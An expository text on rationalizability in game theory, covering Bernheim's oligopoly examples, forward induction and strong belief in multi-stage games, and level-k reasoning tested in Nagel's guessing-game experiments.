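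Rationalizability itself is easier to defend than this objection implies, because its deletions can be read as steps of reasoning, like those that rule out z, Bottom and y in Ann and Bob's first game. But neither Ann nor Bob can work out how likely the other is to choose one surviving strategy instead of another. Bernheim lets them assign any probabilities to the surviving strategies, while Sugden doubts that they can assign probabilities at all. Either way, an observer can learn nothing more from common belief in rationality about which surviving strategies they will choose.

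## How much rationalizability rules out

An observer who assumes common belief in rationality can predict only that players will choose strategies that survive deletion, so the prediction is more useful when fewer survive. Deletion leaves one strategy per player in some games and removes almost nothing in others. Bernheim found both results in a standard model of competing firms, the first with two firms and the second with three.

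### Two firms and three

Each firm decides how much to produce without knowing what the others will produce. All have the same cost per unit and no fixed costs, and they sell everything they make at a price that falls as total output rises. In suitable units, a firm's profit is

q × (1 − q − r),

where q is its own output and r is its rivals' total output. Its best response is (1 − r)/2, or 0 if r is above 1. A firm with no rivals would produce 1/2, the monopoly output.

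If the firm is unsure about r, its expected profit depends on r only through the average of its forecast, so we can treat each forecast as a single number. It also makes no difference whether we allow a firm to think its rivals' outputs are correlated.

Suppose no firm can produce more than 1. The table shows the outputs left after each round of deletion.

| Round | Two firms | Three firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
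| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 4 | 5/16 to 3/8 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 |

With two firms, if a firm's rival never produces more than 1/2, the firm's best response is at least 1/4. If the rival produces at least 1/4, the best response is at most 3/8. Each round halves the interval of remaining outputs, so after ten rounds it is less than 0.001 wide. Only the equilibrium output, 1/3, survives every round.

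With three firms, the two rivals may together produce anything from 0 to 1, so any output from 0 to 1/2 is a best response to some expectation about them. A firm can defend an output of 0.3 by expecting 0.2 from each rival, and each rival would produce 0.2 if it expected 0.3 from each of the others. Every output q from 0 to 1/2 forms such a cycle with 1/2 − q. The equilibrium output, 1/4, is the only one that is a best response to both rivals producing the same amount.

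In equilibrium, each of the three firms earns 1/16. But each may rationally produce 1/2 if it expects the other two to produce nothing, and if all three do so, each loses 1/4.

The number of rivals matters because forecasting errors add up. If a firm overestimates each rival's output by 0.1, it produces 0.05 too little with one rival and 0.1 too little with two. The differences between forecasts therefore shrink at each step of the chain of beliefs when there is one rival, but can persist forever when there are two.

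### When several equilibria or an unstable one leave a continuum

Bernheim generalised this to games in which players choose from a continuous range and each forecast has exactly one best response, which varies smoothly with the forecast. Let s be a list of strategies, one per player, and let f(s) be the list of everyone's best responses to it. Then s is an equilibrium when f(s) = s. Applying f repeatedly gives Cournot's process, in which players respond to each other's last move.

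He proved that a whole continuum of strategies is point-rationalizable if any one of these conditions holds:

- The game has more than one equilibrium.
- Cournot's process fails to approach equilibrium strategies from some starting point.
- At some equilibrium, the matrix of derivatives of f has an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1.

The eigenvalue condition means that the process magnifies some small departures from equilibrium. If all N firms in the oligopoly depart from equilibrium by the same small amount, the next step multiplies the departure by −(N − 1)/2. This factor is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. With three firms, the departure changes sign at each step without growing or shrinking, so the second condition applies but the third doesn't.

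The proof for several equilibria starts with a line between two of them. We replace each point on the line with the best responses to that point. The two ends stay where they are, because an equilibrium is a best response to itself. Since f is continuous, the rest of the line becomes an unbroken curve between them. We repeat this indefinitely and collect all the points that the successive curves approach. There are infinitely many of these points, and each is a best response to another, so deletion never removes them.

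In nearly all games of this kind, three conditions are necessary for equilibrium strategies to be the only point-rationalizable ones: the equilibrium is unique, Cournot's process reaches it from every starting point, and no eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value. With two players, these conditions are also sufficient if we slightly strengthen the eigenvalue condition so that every small departure from equilibrium shrinks immediately. With more players, even the strengthened conditions aren't sufficient, because Cournot's process has everyone respond to the same list of strategies, while in a chain of beliefs Ann and Bob may expect Carol to do different things.

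For any number of players I, Bernheim gives a sufficient condition that allows for such disagreement:

d(f(s), f(s′)) < d(s, s′) / √(I − 1) for any two different lists s and s′,

where d is distance. Each player then has exactly one rationalizable strategy. With two players, f only has to bring any two lists closer together. With three, it has to reduce their distance to less than about 71 percent.

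We can test this by letting the three firms sell slightly different products, so that a rival's output lowers a firm's price only c times as much as the firm's own output does. The best response becomes (1 − cr)/2, and f multiplies distances by at most c. The condition guarantees a single output if c is below 0.71. But working through the rounds shows that any c below 1 is enough, because each round multiplies the width of the interval by c. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and even a little product differentiation restores a single prediction.

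Both kinds of result still hold when the game changes slightly. But Bernheim considers the requirements for uniqueness so demanding that he would ordinarily expect "multiplicity to be a severe problem".

### Games in which one equilibrium is enough

Rationalizability can rule out more in *supermodular* games, in which a player has more to gain from raising her own action when others raise theirs. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi 2025) restates Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1990 result that, in these games, the highest strategies to survive the deletion of strictly dominated strategies form the largest equilibrium, and the lowest form the smallest. So if a game has only one equilibrium, only the strategies in that equilibrium survive.

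Suppose Ann and Bob each choose how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into a joint project, and each one's best response is 1/4 plus half the other's effort. Repeatedly deleting efforts that are never best responses leaves the range from 1/4 to 3/4, then 3/8 to 5/8, and in the limit only 1/2. Now suppose instead that the best response to an effort of x is 3x² − 2x³. The equilibrium efforts are 0, 1/2 and 1, but every effort from 0 to 1 is rationalizable.

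In the first version, the upper limit in each round is the best response to the previous upper limit, so it can stop changing only at an equilibrium. In the oligopoly, a firm produces most when it expects its rivals to produce least, so each round's upper limit is the best response to the previous lower limit, and vice versa. These limits can stop changing away from equilibrium. With three firms, 0 is a best response when both rivals produce 1/2, and 1/2 is a best response when both produce 0, although neither is an equilibrium output.

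### Weakly dominated choices

Rationalizability also allows some choices that hardly anyone would defend, such as naming 1,000 in Machina's game, where the lower number wins.

Bernheim's perfect rationalizability rules this out by requiring each player to name every number k with at least some small probability ε_k. Naming 1 then gives a higher expected payoff than naming any larger k, by at least ε₁ + … + ε_k, whatever else the opponent does. Players therefore name 1 as often as these minimum probabilities allow. As the sum of the minimums shrinks to zero, only 1 is left. The sum has to shrink, not just each ε_k, because players could otherwise still have to name other, ever larger numbers half the time.

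Pearce's alternative, *cautious rationalizability*, does not rely on mistakes. Players give positive probability only to choices that a rational opponent might make. We find the rationalizable strategies, delete those that are not best responses to any belief giving every remaining opposing strategy some probability, and repeat both steps with the strategies that remain. In Machina's game every number is rationalizable, so a cautious player considers them all possible and names 1.

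Caution is harder to apply repeatedly than once. In *Admissibility and Common Knowledge*, Asheim and Dufwenberg (1996) use the following game, in which Ann chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

All five strategies are rationalizable, but Top weakly dominates Bottom. Once we delete Bottom, Left weakly dominates Right, and once we delete Right, Ann prefers Top to Middle. Repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies therefore leaves only Top and Left, and so does cautious rationalizability.

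Bob gets the same payoff from Left and Right if Ann plays Top. He should choose Left if he thinks Middle is more likely than Bottom, and Right if he thinks the opposite. The procedure eliminates both Middle and Bottom, but it selects Left for Bob because it eliminates Bottom first. This assumes that Bob should think Bottom less likely than Middle just because Bottom takes fewer steps to rule out, an inference that Asheim and Dufwenberg call questionable at best.

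Under perfect rationalizability, the strategies that survive depend on which mistakes are more likely. If Ann is more likely to play Middle by mistake than Bottom, only Top and Left survive, but if Bottom is the more likely mistake, Middle and Right survive as well. Cubitt and Sugden's procedure, which sorts strategies into permissible and impermissible, can't classify any of them here, because each strategy is a best response to some beliefs and not to others.

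A weaker procedure deletes weakly dominated strategies once and then only strictly dominated ones. In this game it removes only Bottom. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, showed that rationality justifies no further deletions when players are unsure of each other's payoffs. If Bob suspects that Ann's payoffs may differ slightly from those in the table, he has no reason to be sure that she is less likely to play Bottom than Middle.

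Players who, like the two drivers, are only *almost* certain of each other's rationality and caution end up with the same procedure. Dekel and Gul explain in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that full certainty won't work, because Bob can't be certain that Ann will avoid a strategy and also give it positive probability. They therefore deny that caution and common knowledge justify repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies.

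But the modest procedure can also delete too little. Suppose we change only Ann's payoffs so that Top and Middle always give her 1 and Bottom always gives her 0. Middle is now as good for her as Top, and Bottom is strictly dominated. A cautious Bob surely ought to consider Middle more likely than Bottom and choose Left. Yet the procedure keeps Right, because Bob may be certain that Ann will play Top, in which case Left and Right are equally good for him.

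Asheim and Dufwenberg analyze both games by asking which *sets* of best responses each player might have. Bob must consider every strategy in Ann's set infinitely more likely than any strategy outside it. In the changed game, her set is always Top and Middle, so Bob chooses Left. In the original game, her set may be Top alone. Bob then has no basis for comparing Middle with Bottom, so he may still choose Right. This fits intuition better in both games, but the players must reason about each other's whole sets of best responses, which is more than rationalizability requires.

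### When infinitely many rounds are not enough

With two firms, deletion takes infinitely many rounds but reaches 1/3 in the limit. In some games the limit still contains strategies that no belief about the surviving strategies justifies, and deletion has to continue from there. Lipman published the first such game in 1994, and Zoble gives a much simpler kind of example.

In one version, Ann and Bob each name a colour, red or blue, and a positive whole number. Any blue number beats any red number, and within a colour the higher number wins. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both 0.

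Red 1 never wins, while a high enough blue number gives Ann some chance of winning whatever she believes, so the first round deletes red 1. Red 2 could beat only red 1, so the second round deletes red 2, and so on through all the red numbers. Blue 1 survives each of these rounds because Ann can still expect Bob to name one of the remaining red numbers.

Rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on delete every red number. Blue 1 then can't win against anything that remains, so one further round deletes it. The round after that deletes blue 2, and a second infinite sequence of rounds deletes every blue number in this way, so no strategy is rationalizable.

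Such a continuation, called *transfinite*, corresponds to a difference between common belief in rationality and its separate layers. For any finite number of layers, Ann can find a belief that satisfies them and justifies blue 1. But she needs a different belief as the number grows, and no single belief satisfies all the layers. Apt (2007) proved in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* that, for games of any size, the choices compatible with common knowledge of rationality are exactly those that survive when deletion continues until nothing more can be deleted.

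Deleting strategies round by round may take very long. Arieli (2010), in *Rationalizability in continuous games*, considers games with bounded, continuous payoffs and strategy sets that need not be compact. Deletion always ends by the first uncountable ordinal, the first position in the sequence of rounds that has uncountably many rounds before it. No fixed countable number of rounds is enough for all these games.

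Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance*, found similar problems with strict dominance in infinite games. Deletion may not finish in countably many steps, may leave no strategies, and can create spurious equilibria, which are equilibria of the reduced game but not of the original. Compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, the conditions of Bernheim's existence theorem, prevent these problems. Most economic models can meet these conditions, so the transfinite cases matter mainly for what common belief in rationality means.

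### Is the breadth a defect?

Suppose a tax raises the three firms' costs, so the gap between cost and the highest price any buyer would pay falls from 1 to 0.8. In equilibrium, each firm's output falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The range of rationalizable outputs changes from 0–0.5 to 0–0.4. Because these ranges overlap, rationalizability can't predict even whether output will fall.

Apt quotes Aumann's view that the insights a solution concept yields matter more than how plausible its definition sounds. By this standard, a plausible definition doesn't make up for uninformative predictions. *Rationality and Indeterminacy* describes much of the history of game theory as a struggle with this problem. Theorists have responded with stronger versions of rationality, refinements of Nash equilibrium and, more recently, experiments that they hope will lead to sharper hypotheses about behaviour.

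Bernheim agrees that multiplicity is a serious problem for prediction, but he doesn't conclude that the definition is wrong. He thinks the way to reduce multiplicity is to add plausible psychological hypotheses and state them openly. The same problem arises in macroeconomics, where one popular view held that people who know the true model of the economy can work out what will happen, apart from random shocks. Bernheim replies that they also need to know what other people expect, which they may not be able to work out from the model alone.

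The wide range of rationalizable outputs also overstates how uncertain a sensible observer has to be. As Bernheim says, extreme outputs rest on extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures. To produce nothing, one of the three firms must expect both rivals to produce the monopoly output. If it instead considers all outputs from 0 to 1/2 equally likely for each rival, it expects a total of 1/2 and produces 1/4, which is the equilibrium output. But common belief in rationality doesn't imply that the firm considers these outputs equally likely, so this too is an extra assumption about beliefs.

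A narrower prediction isn't necessarily more accurate. In the guessing game, where players try to name a fixed fraction of the average guess, rationalizability leaves only one guess, and real players often don't choose it.

I think the breadth of the rationalizable set fairly reflects what rationality settles, and it is mainly useful for showing where an equilibrium prediction needs further support. For two firms, common belief in rationality is enough to predict an output of 1/3. Anyone who predicts 1/4 for three firms also has to explain why the firms would forecast each other's output correctly, for example because they have observed it for years.

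## Games played in stages: beliefs after an unexpected move

Firms that choose their outputs once can't learn that they were wrong about each other until after they have chosen. In a game with several stages, a player who still has choices to make may see the other player do something she was certain would not happen.

The *centipede game* is the standard example. Ann and Bob take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) uses a version with four steps.

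| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stops at step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at step 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at step 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops at step 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

Rationalizability as defined so far rules out no plans here. If Bob is certain that Ann will stop at step 1, he expects 0 whatever he plans to do later, so every plan is a best response, even one that continues at step 4, where stopping would give him 4 instead of 3. Ann can justify each of her plans by expecting a suitable plan from Bob.

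### Subgame rationalizability

Bernheim proposed a stricter test, *subgame rationalizability*. A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves. A strategy passes the test if the player can defend it with a chain of forecasts in which every strategy is a best response in every subgame, including those that nobody expects to reach.

In the centipede game, Bob must then plan to stop at step 4, where he gets 4 instead of 3. Everyone in the chain knows this, so Ann must plan to stop at step 3, where she gets 3 instead of 2. Bob must therefore plan to stop at step 2, and Ann at step 1. This way of solving a game from its end is called *backward induction*.

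Bernheim showed that the argument works in any finite game of *perfect information*, where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, if no player is indifferent between two endings. Each player then has exactly one subgame rationalizable strategy. Together these strategies form the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium, a list of strategies that is an equilibrium in every subgame. He found it remarkable that equilibrium follows from rationality plus what he called a weak plausibility condition.

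The condition is stronger than it looks, because if Ann continues at step 1, Bob has to predict her next move as though nothing unexpected had happened.

### Forward induction

Pearce's *extensive-form rationalizability* requires players to learn from such moves. (The extensive form of a game describes who moves when and what they know.) Battigalli's *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games* (1997) restates Pearce's complicated definition in terms of the forecasts a player holds at each point where she may have to move. A forecast must fit the moves she has seen, and she may not abandon it until a move contradicts it. Each round of deletion keeps the strategies that are best responses to such forecasts at every point those strategies can reach. At each point, the forecast must also give probability 1 to opposing strategies that survived as many earlier rounds as the observed moves allow.

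In the Battle of the Sexes with an outside option, Ann first chooses between Out, which gives her 3 and ends the game, and In. If she goes in, she and Bob choose simultaneously, with the payoffs that Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, give them:

| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

The first round deletes Ann's plan to go in and play D, which gives her at most 2. Her plan to go in and play U survives because it is a best response if she thinks the probability that Bob will play L is at least 3/4. Both of Bob's strategies survive.

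Round two deletes R. If Bob sees Ann go in, he has to explain her move with a strategy that survived round one. The only such strategy that includes going in is to go in and play U, and his best response to U is L.

Round three deletes Out. Ann is now certain that Bob will play L, so she expects 4 from going in.

This reasoning is called *forward induction*, because Bob uses Ann's past move to predict her next one. Subgame rationalizability doesn't require it. Bob may plan to play R because he thinks Ann would play D if she went in, and Ann may stay out because she expects R. That pair of plans is even a subgame perfect equilibrium, but it depends on Bob ignoring what he could infer from her going in.

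Bernheim sketched the same idea with a different game. He argued that a move can reveal a player's beliefs only if players may hold different beliefs, so this reasoning doesn't fit an approach that assumes equilibrium.

Forward induction can also lead to stranger conclusions. Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*, discusses a Battle of the Sexes in which one player, Ann, can publicly burn money first. Suppose she can burn 1.5, and gets 3 from her favourite outcome, 1 from Bob's and 0 if they fail to coordinate.

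If Ann burns the money and then aims for Bob's favourite, she gets at most −0.5, which is worse than anything that can happen if she doesn't burn it. So when Bob sees her burn it, he concludes that she is aiming for her own favourite and goes along, which leaves her with 1.5. Since she can get 1.5 this way, it makes no sense for her to keep the money and aim for Bob's favourite, which gives her at most 1. So if she keeps it, Bob again concludes that she is aiming for her own favourite and goes along. Ann therefore keeps the money and gets her full 3, because she had the option of burning it.

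By the end of this argument, burning money is itself irrational, since it brings her 1.5 instead of 3, so it is unclear why Bob should interpret it as a rational player's move. Battigalli answers that there are degrees of irrationality. Burning the money and then aiming for her own favourite is a best response to some belief, but burning it and aiming for Bob's favourite never is. Under his *best rationalization principle*, players should attribute to others the most rational strategies that fit what they have seen.

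### Reny's and Basu's objection

Suppose Ann continues at step 1 of the centipede game. If the players still had common belief in rationality, Bob would expect her to stop at step 3 and would therefore stop at step 2. Ann would have foreseen this and stopped at step 1. Since she didn't, the players cannot hold all of these beliefs. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that in most games with stages, common belief in rationality cannot last throughout play.

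This matters even if nobody makes the surprising move, because Ann has to consider how Bob would react to it. He might decide that she always continues. If he continues at step 2, he gets 4 if she continues again and he then stops, but only 1 if she stops at step 3. He should continue if he thinks she is more than 1/3 likely to continue again. If Ann thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that he will continue, she does better to continue at step 1 and stop at step 3. So both can start the game with common belief in rationality and still depart from backward induction without making a mistake.

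The economist Kaushik Basu raised similar difficulties in 1990. In Battigalli's summary of the criticism, extensive-form rationalizability seems to assume that rationality is common knowledge at points that only irrational play could reach. A player might also profit by pretending to be irrational.

Battigalli replies that the theory doesn't assume this. Players start with a ranked list of hypotheses about each other, and when a move refutes one, they fall back on the strongest that remains. Their common belief that everyone reasons this way holds only at the start. This removes the contradiction, but it rules out by assumption that Ann could fool Bob by pretending to be irrational, because the theory fixes in advance how he will interpret her moves.

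### Strong belief

Battigalli and Siniscalchi turned this reply into a precise condition on beliefs. A player *strongly believes* something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain after every sequence of moves compatible with it. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he gives up that belief only when no rational Ann could have made the moves he has seen.

Under first-order strong belief in rationality, a rational player strongly believes that the other player is rational. Under second-order strong belief, she also strongly believes that the other is rational and has first-order strong belief in rationality. If a move rules out this second belief, she still believes that the other is rational, as long as the moves so far are consistent with that.

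At the start of the centipede game, Bob thinks Ann has reasoned far enough to stop immediately. When she continues, he has to drop that belief, but he can still think that she is rational and that she strongly believes he is too. If so, she expects him to stop at step 4 and plans to stop at step 3, and she continued only because she hadn't worked out that he would stop at step 2. Bob therefore stops at step 2. Ann anticipates this and stops at step 1.

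Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that, in a complete type structure, rationality and m-th order strong belief in rationality allow exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of Pearce's deletion. This is the counterpart of the theorem for simultaneous games. In perfect-information games without ties, the strategies that survive every round lead to the backward-induction outcome.

The players' plans may still differ from backward induction. In a game of Reny's with the same four steps, the endings give Ann and Bob (3, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3) and (4, 0), in the order of the table above. Under backward induction, Bob would stop at step 2 because he expects Ann to stop at step 3. But Ann could have had 3 by stopping at step 1, and stopping at step 3 gives her only 2. If she is rational and continued, she must be hoping for the final 4, so Bob should expect her to continue again. He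 therefore continues at step 2, planning to stop at step 4 and get 3. Ann still stops at step 1, because continuing against this plan would give her at most 2.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem shows what Pearce's procedure requires one to assume about how people revise their beliefs. They consider these assumptions rather strong and say that the theorem is not an unqualified endorsement of the procedure.

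*Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings* (Catonini, 2017) uses an example to show why it matters which belief a surprised player drops. Ann may try to bribe Bob, a public officer. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, she can carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or go to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3.

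If Ann expects Bob to report her, she won't offer a bribe. So if she offers one, Bob can't believe both that she is rational and that she expected him to report her. If there is a firm social convention that officers report bribes, he may keep believing that she expected a report and decide that she is irrational. An irrational Ann might well go to the prosecutor, so he reports her. But if Bob had merely announced that he would report bribes, he may think that she is rational and didn't take him seriously. He then expects her to carry out her plan, and he accepts. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but Ann offers the bribe only if she expects the second reaction.

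Forward induction also depends on what players know about the possible payoffs. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2022) found in *Rationalization, Robustness and Unique Selections* that if this knowledge is only almost common, players who try to explain each other's moves may face more uncertainty about what will happen than players who don't.

### When context limits the possible beliefs

The theorem about strong belief requires a complete type structure, in which players may hold any beliefs at all. Under strong belief, leaving out types can bring back a strategy that deletion has removed, whereas in a simultaneous game it can only narrow the prediction.

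Suppose everyone takes for granted that Bob always goes for his best outcome in the Battle of the Sexes. Brandenburger and colleagues represent this with a type structure in which every type of Ann is certain that Bob will play R. Every rational type of Ann then stays out. If she goes in anyway, no rational type of hers would make that move, so Bob may expect D and play R without violating strong belief in her rationality. Pearce's procedure deletes Out in round three, but here Out is compatible with every order of strong belief, so an observer who sees Ann stay out can't conclude that her reasoning stopped early.

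In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) described the behaviour that common strong belief in rationality allows across all type structures. Brandenburger and colleagues later did the same for any finite number of orders of belief, in a broad class of games. They replace the single deletion procedure with many sequences of shrinking sets. Each strategy in a set must be a best response to some belief under which the player strongly believes, for each earlier set, that opponents play strategies from it. The set must also contain every other best response to that belief. Pearce's procedure is one of these sequences, but others leave out some justifiable strategies at the start and may keep strategies that his deletes.

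In the centipede game, this affects the two players differently. For Ann, who moves first, continuing longer implies fewer steps of reasoning in any type structure. If she continues at step 1 and stops at step 3, her behaviour fits rationality and second-order strong belief in rationality, but not third-order strong belief.

The inference fails for Bob because he may have been certain that Ann would stop at step 1 if she were rational. Once she continues, he can believe anything about her, including that she will continue again, so continuing at step 2 is compatible with every order. Strong belief excludes only his plan to continue at both his turns, which isn't rational whatever he believes. Ann can't revise her beliefs in this way at step 1, since she has not yet seen Bob do anything unexpected.

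A similar problem arises when the Prisoner's Dilemma is played three times. Suppose mutual cooperation in a period gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Pearce's procedure deletes third-period cooperation in its first round, second-period cooperation in its second, and first-period cooperation in its third. So if Ann cooperates in the second period, it seems she can't both be rational and strongly believe that Bob is.

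But suppose she defected in the first period and Bob surprised her by cooperating. If she had been certain that a rational Bob would defect, she may now believe anything about him. She might expect him to cooperate in the second period, and to cooperate again in the third only if she cooperates in the second. Cooperating in the second period and defecting in the third then gives her 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both gives her 5 + 1 = 6. Brandenburger and colleagues show that her cooperation is compatible with every order of strong belief in rationality.

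But Ann can't plan to cooperate in the second period whatever Bob does in the first. At least one first move must be possible for a rational Bob. If he makes that move, she must go on believing that he is rational and will defect in the third period whatever she does, so she should defect in the second. An experimenter who only watches people play sees what Ann does after one of Bob's possible first moves, and can't tell whether she would also have cooperated after the other. Brandenburger and colleagues point out that asking subjects in advance what they would do in every situation can reveal this, provided their answers match how they would actually play. A subject who would cooperate in the second period whatever the other player did in the first is not both rational and certain, for as long as the moves allow, that the other player is rational.

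## Reasoning that stops: finite rounds and level-k models

A rationalizable strategy must be justifiable at every level of belief, but nobody works through infinitely many levels. Bernheim himself raised this problem, and considered players who check only a few levels and players who ignore beliefs altogether and react to what the others did last time. In the 1990s, experimenters began to measure how many levels people use, and the level-k models they built became a standard tool of experimental game theory.

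### Checking only some of the levels

Bernheim calls a strategy *k-rationalizable* if the first k levels of conjectures behind it are consistent. Ann must be able to explain why Bob would make the choice she expects, and perhaps why he would hold the belief behind it, but at some point she may leave a belief unexplained. The k-rationalizable strategies are those that survive k rounds of deletion.

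If strategy sets are compact and payoffs continuous, stopping after enough rounds leaves almost the same strategies as continuing forever. For any distance ε > 0, there is a number K such that every strategy that survives more than K rounds lies within ε of a rationalizable one.

Suppose this were false. Then after every round, some surviving strategy would be at least ε away from every rationalizable one. We pick one such strategy after each round. Because the strategy sets are compact, a subsequence of these picks converges to some strategy s. The survivors of round n form a closed set that contains all later picks, so it also contains s. Since this holds for every n, s is rationalizable. But some of the picks are closer than ε to s, which contradicts how we chose them.

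How large K must be depends on the game. With two competing firms, seven rounds leave a range of outputs less than 0.01 wide. In Machina's game, where the lower number wins, seven rounds leave 999,993 choices if the highest number allowed is a million. Bernheim doubted that people reason far enough in practice for us to rely on this result.

### Reacting to the last period

His second approach uses Cournot's process, in which each player best-responds to the others' last moves. The players may start anywhere. From the next period on, every choice is a best response to moves the others actually made, so it survives the first round of deletion. One period later, every choice is a best response to strategies that survived the first round, so it survives the second. After k periods, the players use only strategies that survive k rounds, although none of them has thought about anyone's beliefs.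 They therefore end up near the point-rationalizable strategies, and in a finite game they eventually use only those.

Two competing firms approach the equilibrium output in this way. Three firms that start by producing nothing alternate forever between producing 1/2 each and producing nothing. Both outputs are rationalizable, so the process is consistent with Bernheim's prediction even though it never converges. But the firms' forecasts are wrong in every period, and real managers would presumably notice.

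### The guessing game

The best-known experiments on limited reasoning use a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. Whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it. Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, trace the game to Ledoux, who ran it in 1981 with 2,898 players, and say that a 1986 book by Hervé Moulin introduced it to economists.

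The game resembles a newspaper contest that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Keynes compared the stock market to this contest and thought that some people practise "the fourth, fifth, and higher degrees" of anticipating others. When players are asked to guess two thirds of the average, each further step of reasoning leads to a lower number, which makes these degrees visible.

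The average guess can't be above 100, so the target, which is two-thirds of the average, can't be above 66.7, and there seems to be no reason to guess higher. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4. The next limits are 29.6 and 19.8, and after m rounds the limit is 100 × (2/3)ᵐ. Only 0 survives every round, and everyone guessing 0 is the only equilibrium.

This is correct if payoffs depend on how close each guess is to the target and the group is large enough that one guess hardly affects the average. With a fixed prize, the argument works only with weak dominance. If everyone else guesses 100, a guess of 90 wins the whole prize and no other guess, including 66, could win more, so 90 is a best response to that belief.

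Seel and Tsakas worked out that when guesses must be whole numbers, strict dominance removes only the highest remaining number in each round, first 100, then 99, and so on. In groups of 15 to 18, deletion stops after 99 rounds and leaves 0 and 1, because a player who guesses 0 loses when everyone else guesses 1. A guess of 33 therefore survives 67 rounds, so an experimenter who pays a fixed prize can't infer a player's order of belief in rationality from the sequence 66.7, 44.4, 29.6.

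### What people guessed

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports ten sessions of this game, each with 15 to 18 people seated far apart in a classroom. Each group played four periods and saw all the guesses after each one. The prize in each period was 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. The target was two thirds of the average guess in four sessions, half in three, and four thirds in the other three.

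In the first period of the two-thirds sessions, the average guess was 36.7, and none of the 67 participants guessed the equilibrium number, 0. Only about one in ten guessed above 67, so most people avoided the plainly bad numbers but remained far from equilibrium.

Nagel's explanation starts from 50, the average guess of people who choose at random. Someone who expects an average of 50 guesses 33.3. Someone who expects others to reason this way guesses 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. Almost half the guesses fell between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, with few in between, and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps. Given the other guesses, the best guess would have been about 25, so two steps were about the right number, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

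The different targets helped Nagel test whether people start at 50 or at 100, as the deletion argument does. With a target of half the average, both starting points lead to 25 and 12.5, so the guesses can't show which one people used. The two-thirds sessions do separate them, and guesses there did not cluster around 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and 19.8, the values that follow from starting at 100.

Seel and Tsakas show that when the target is four-thirds of the average, every whole number from 0 to 100 is rationalizable in groups of this size. Even 0 is a best response if everyone else guesses 0, because one person's higher guess barely moves the average. Rationalizability therefore rules out none of these guesses, yet guesses in the four-thirds sessions again clustered around steps from 50, which here go up to 66.7 and 88.9.

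Guesses fell over time when the target was below the average. In the two-thirds sessions, the median started between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. But people did not seem to learn to reason further. When Nagel counted steps from the previous period's average, the most common number stayed at two. The share of participants who took one step, as in Cournot's process, fell from 21 to 10 percent between the second and fourth periods.

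Nagel found a simpler rule that fitted about 73 percent of the changes in behaviour. Players who had guessed too high relative to the average they started from cut their next guess by a larger proportion, and those who had guessed too low cut theirs by a smaller one. A group can therefore approach equilibrium without anyone reasoning more deeply.

### The level-k model

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had found similar behaviour in 1994, in games with a few strategies laid out in a table. Many of their subjects seemed to reason one or two steps, and others played an equilibrium strategy. In 2001, Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta also tracked the order in which subjects looked up information. The *level-k model* grew out of this work.

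A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, the *anchor*, which is usually to choose every strategy with equal probability. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Many modellers assume that nobody is at level 0 and that it exists only as what level-1 players believe about others. The model does not specify whether Ann stops at level 2 because she can't go further or because she thinks Bob won't.

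A level-k player mentally responds to the choices of the level below, just as Cournot's players respond to last period's choices. Bernheim's reasoning about adjustment over time therefore also applies to level-k models. Schipper and Zhou (2024) use it in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* to prove that every level-k choice is k-rationalizable, whatever the anchor.

A level-1 choice is a best response to a belief, the anchor, so it survives the first round of deletion. A level-2 player is certain that the others will make level-1 choices, so her choice survives the second round, and so on. With three or more players, the theorem concerns correlated rationalizability.

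In the guessing game, level k guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is half the highest guess that survives k rounds of elimination. With k = 1, for example, a rational player who may believe anything about the others can guess any number up to 66.7, while a level-1 player guesses 33.3.

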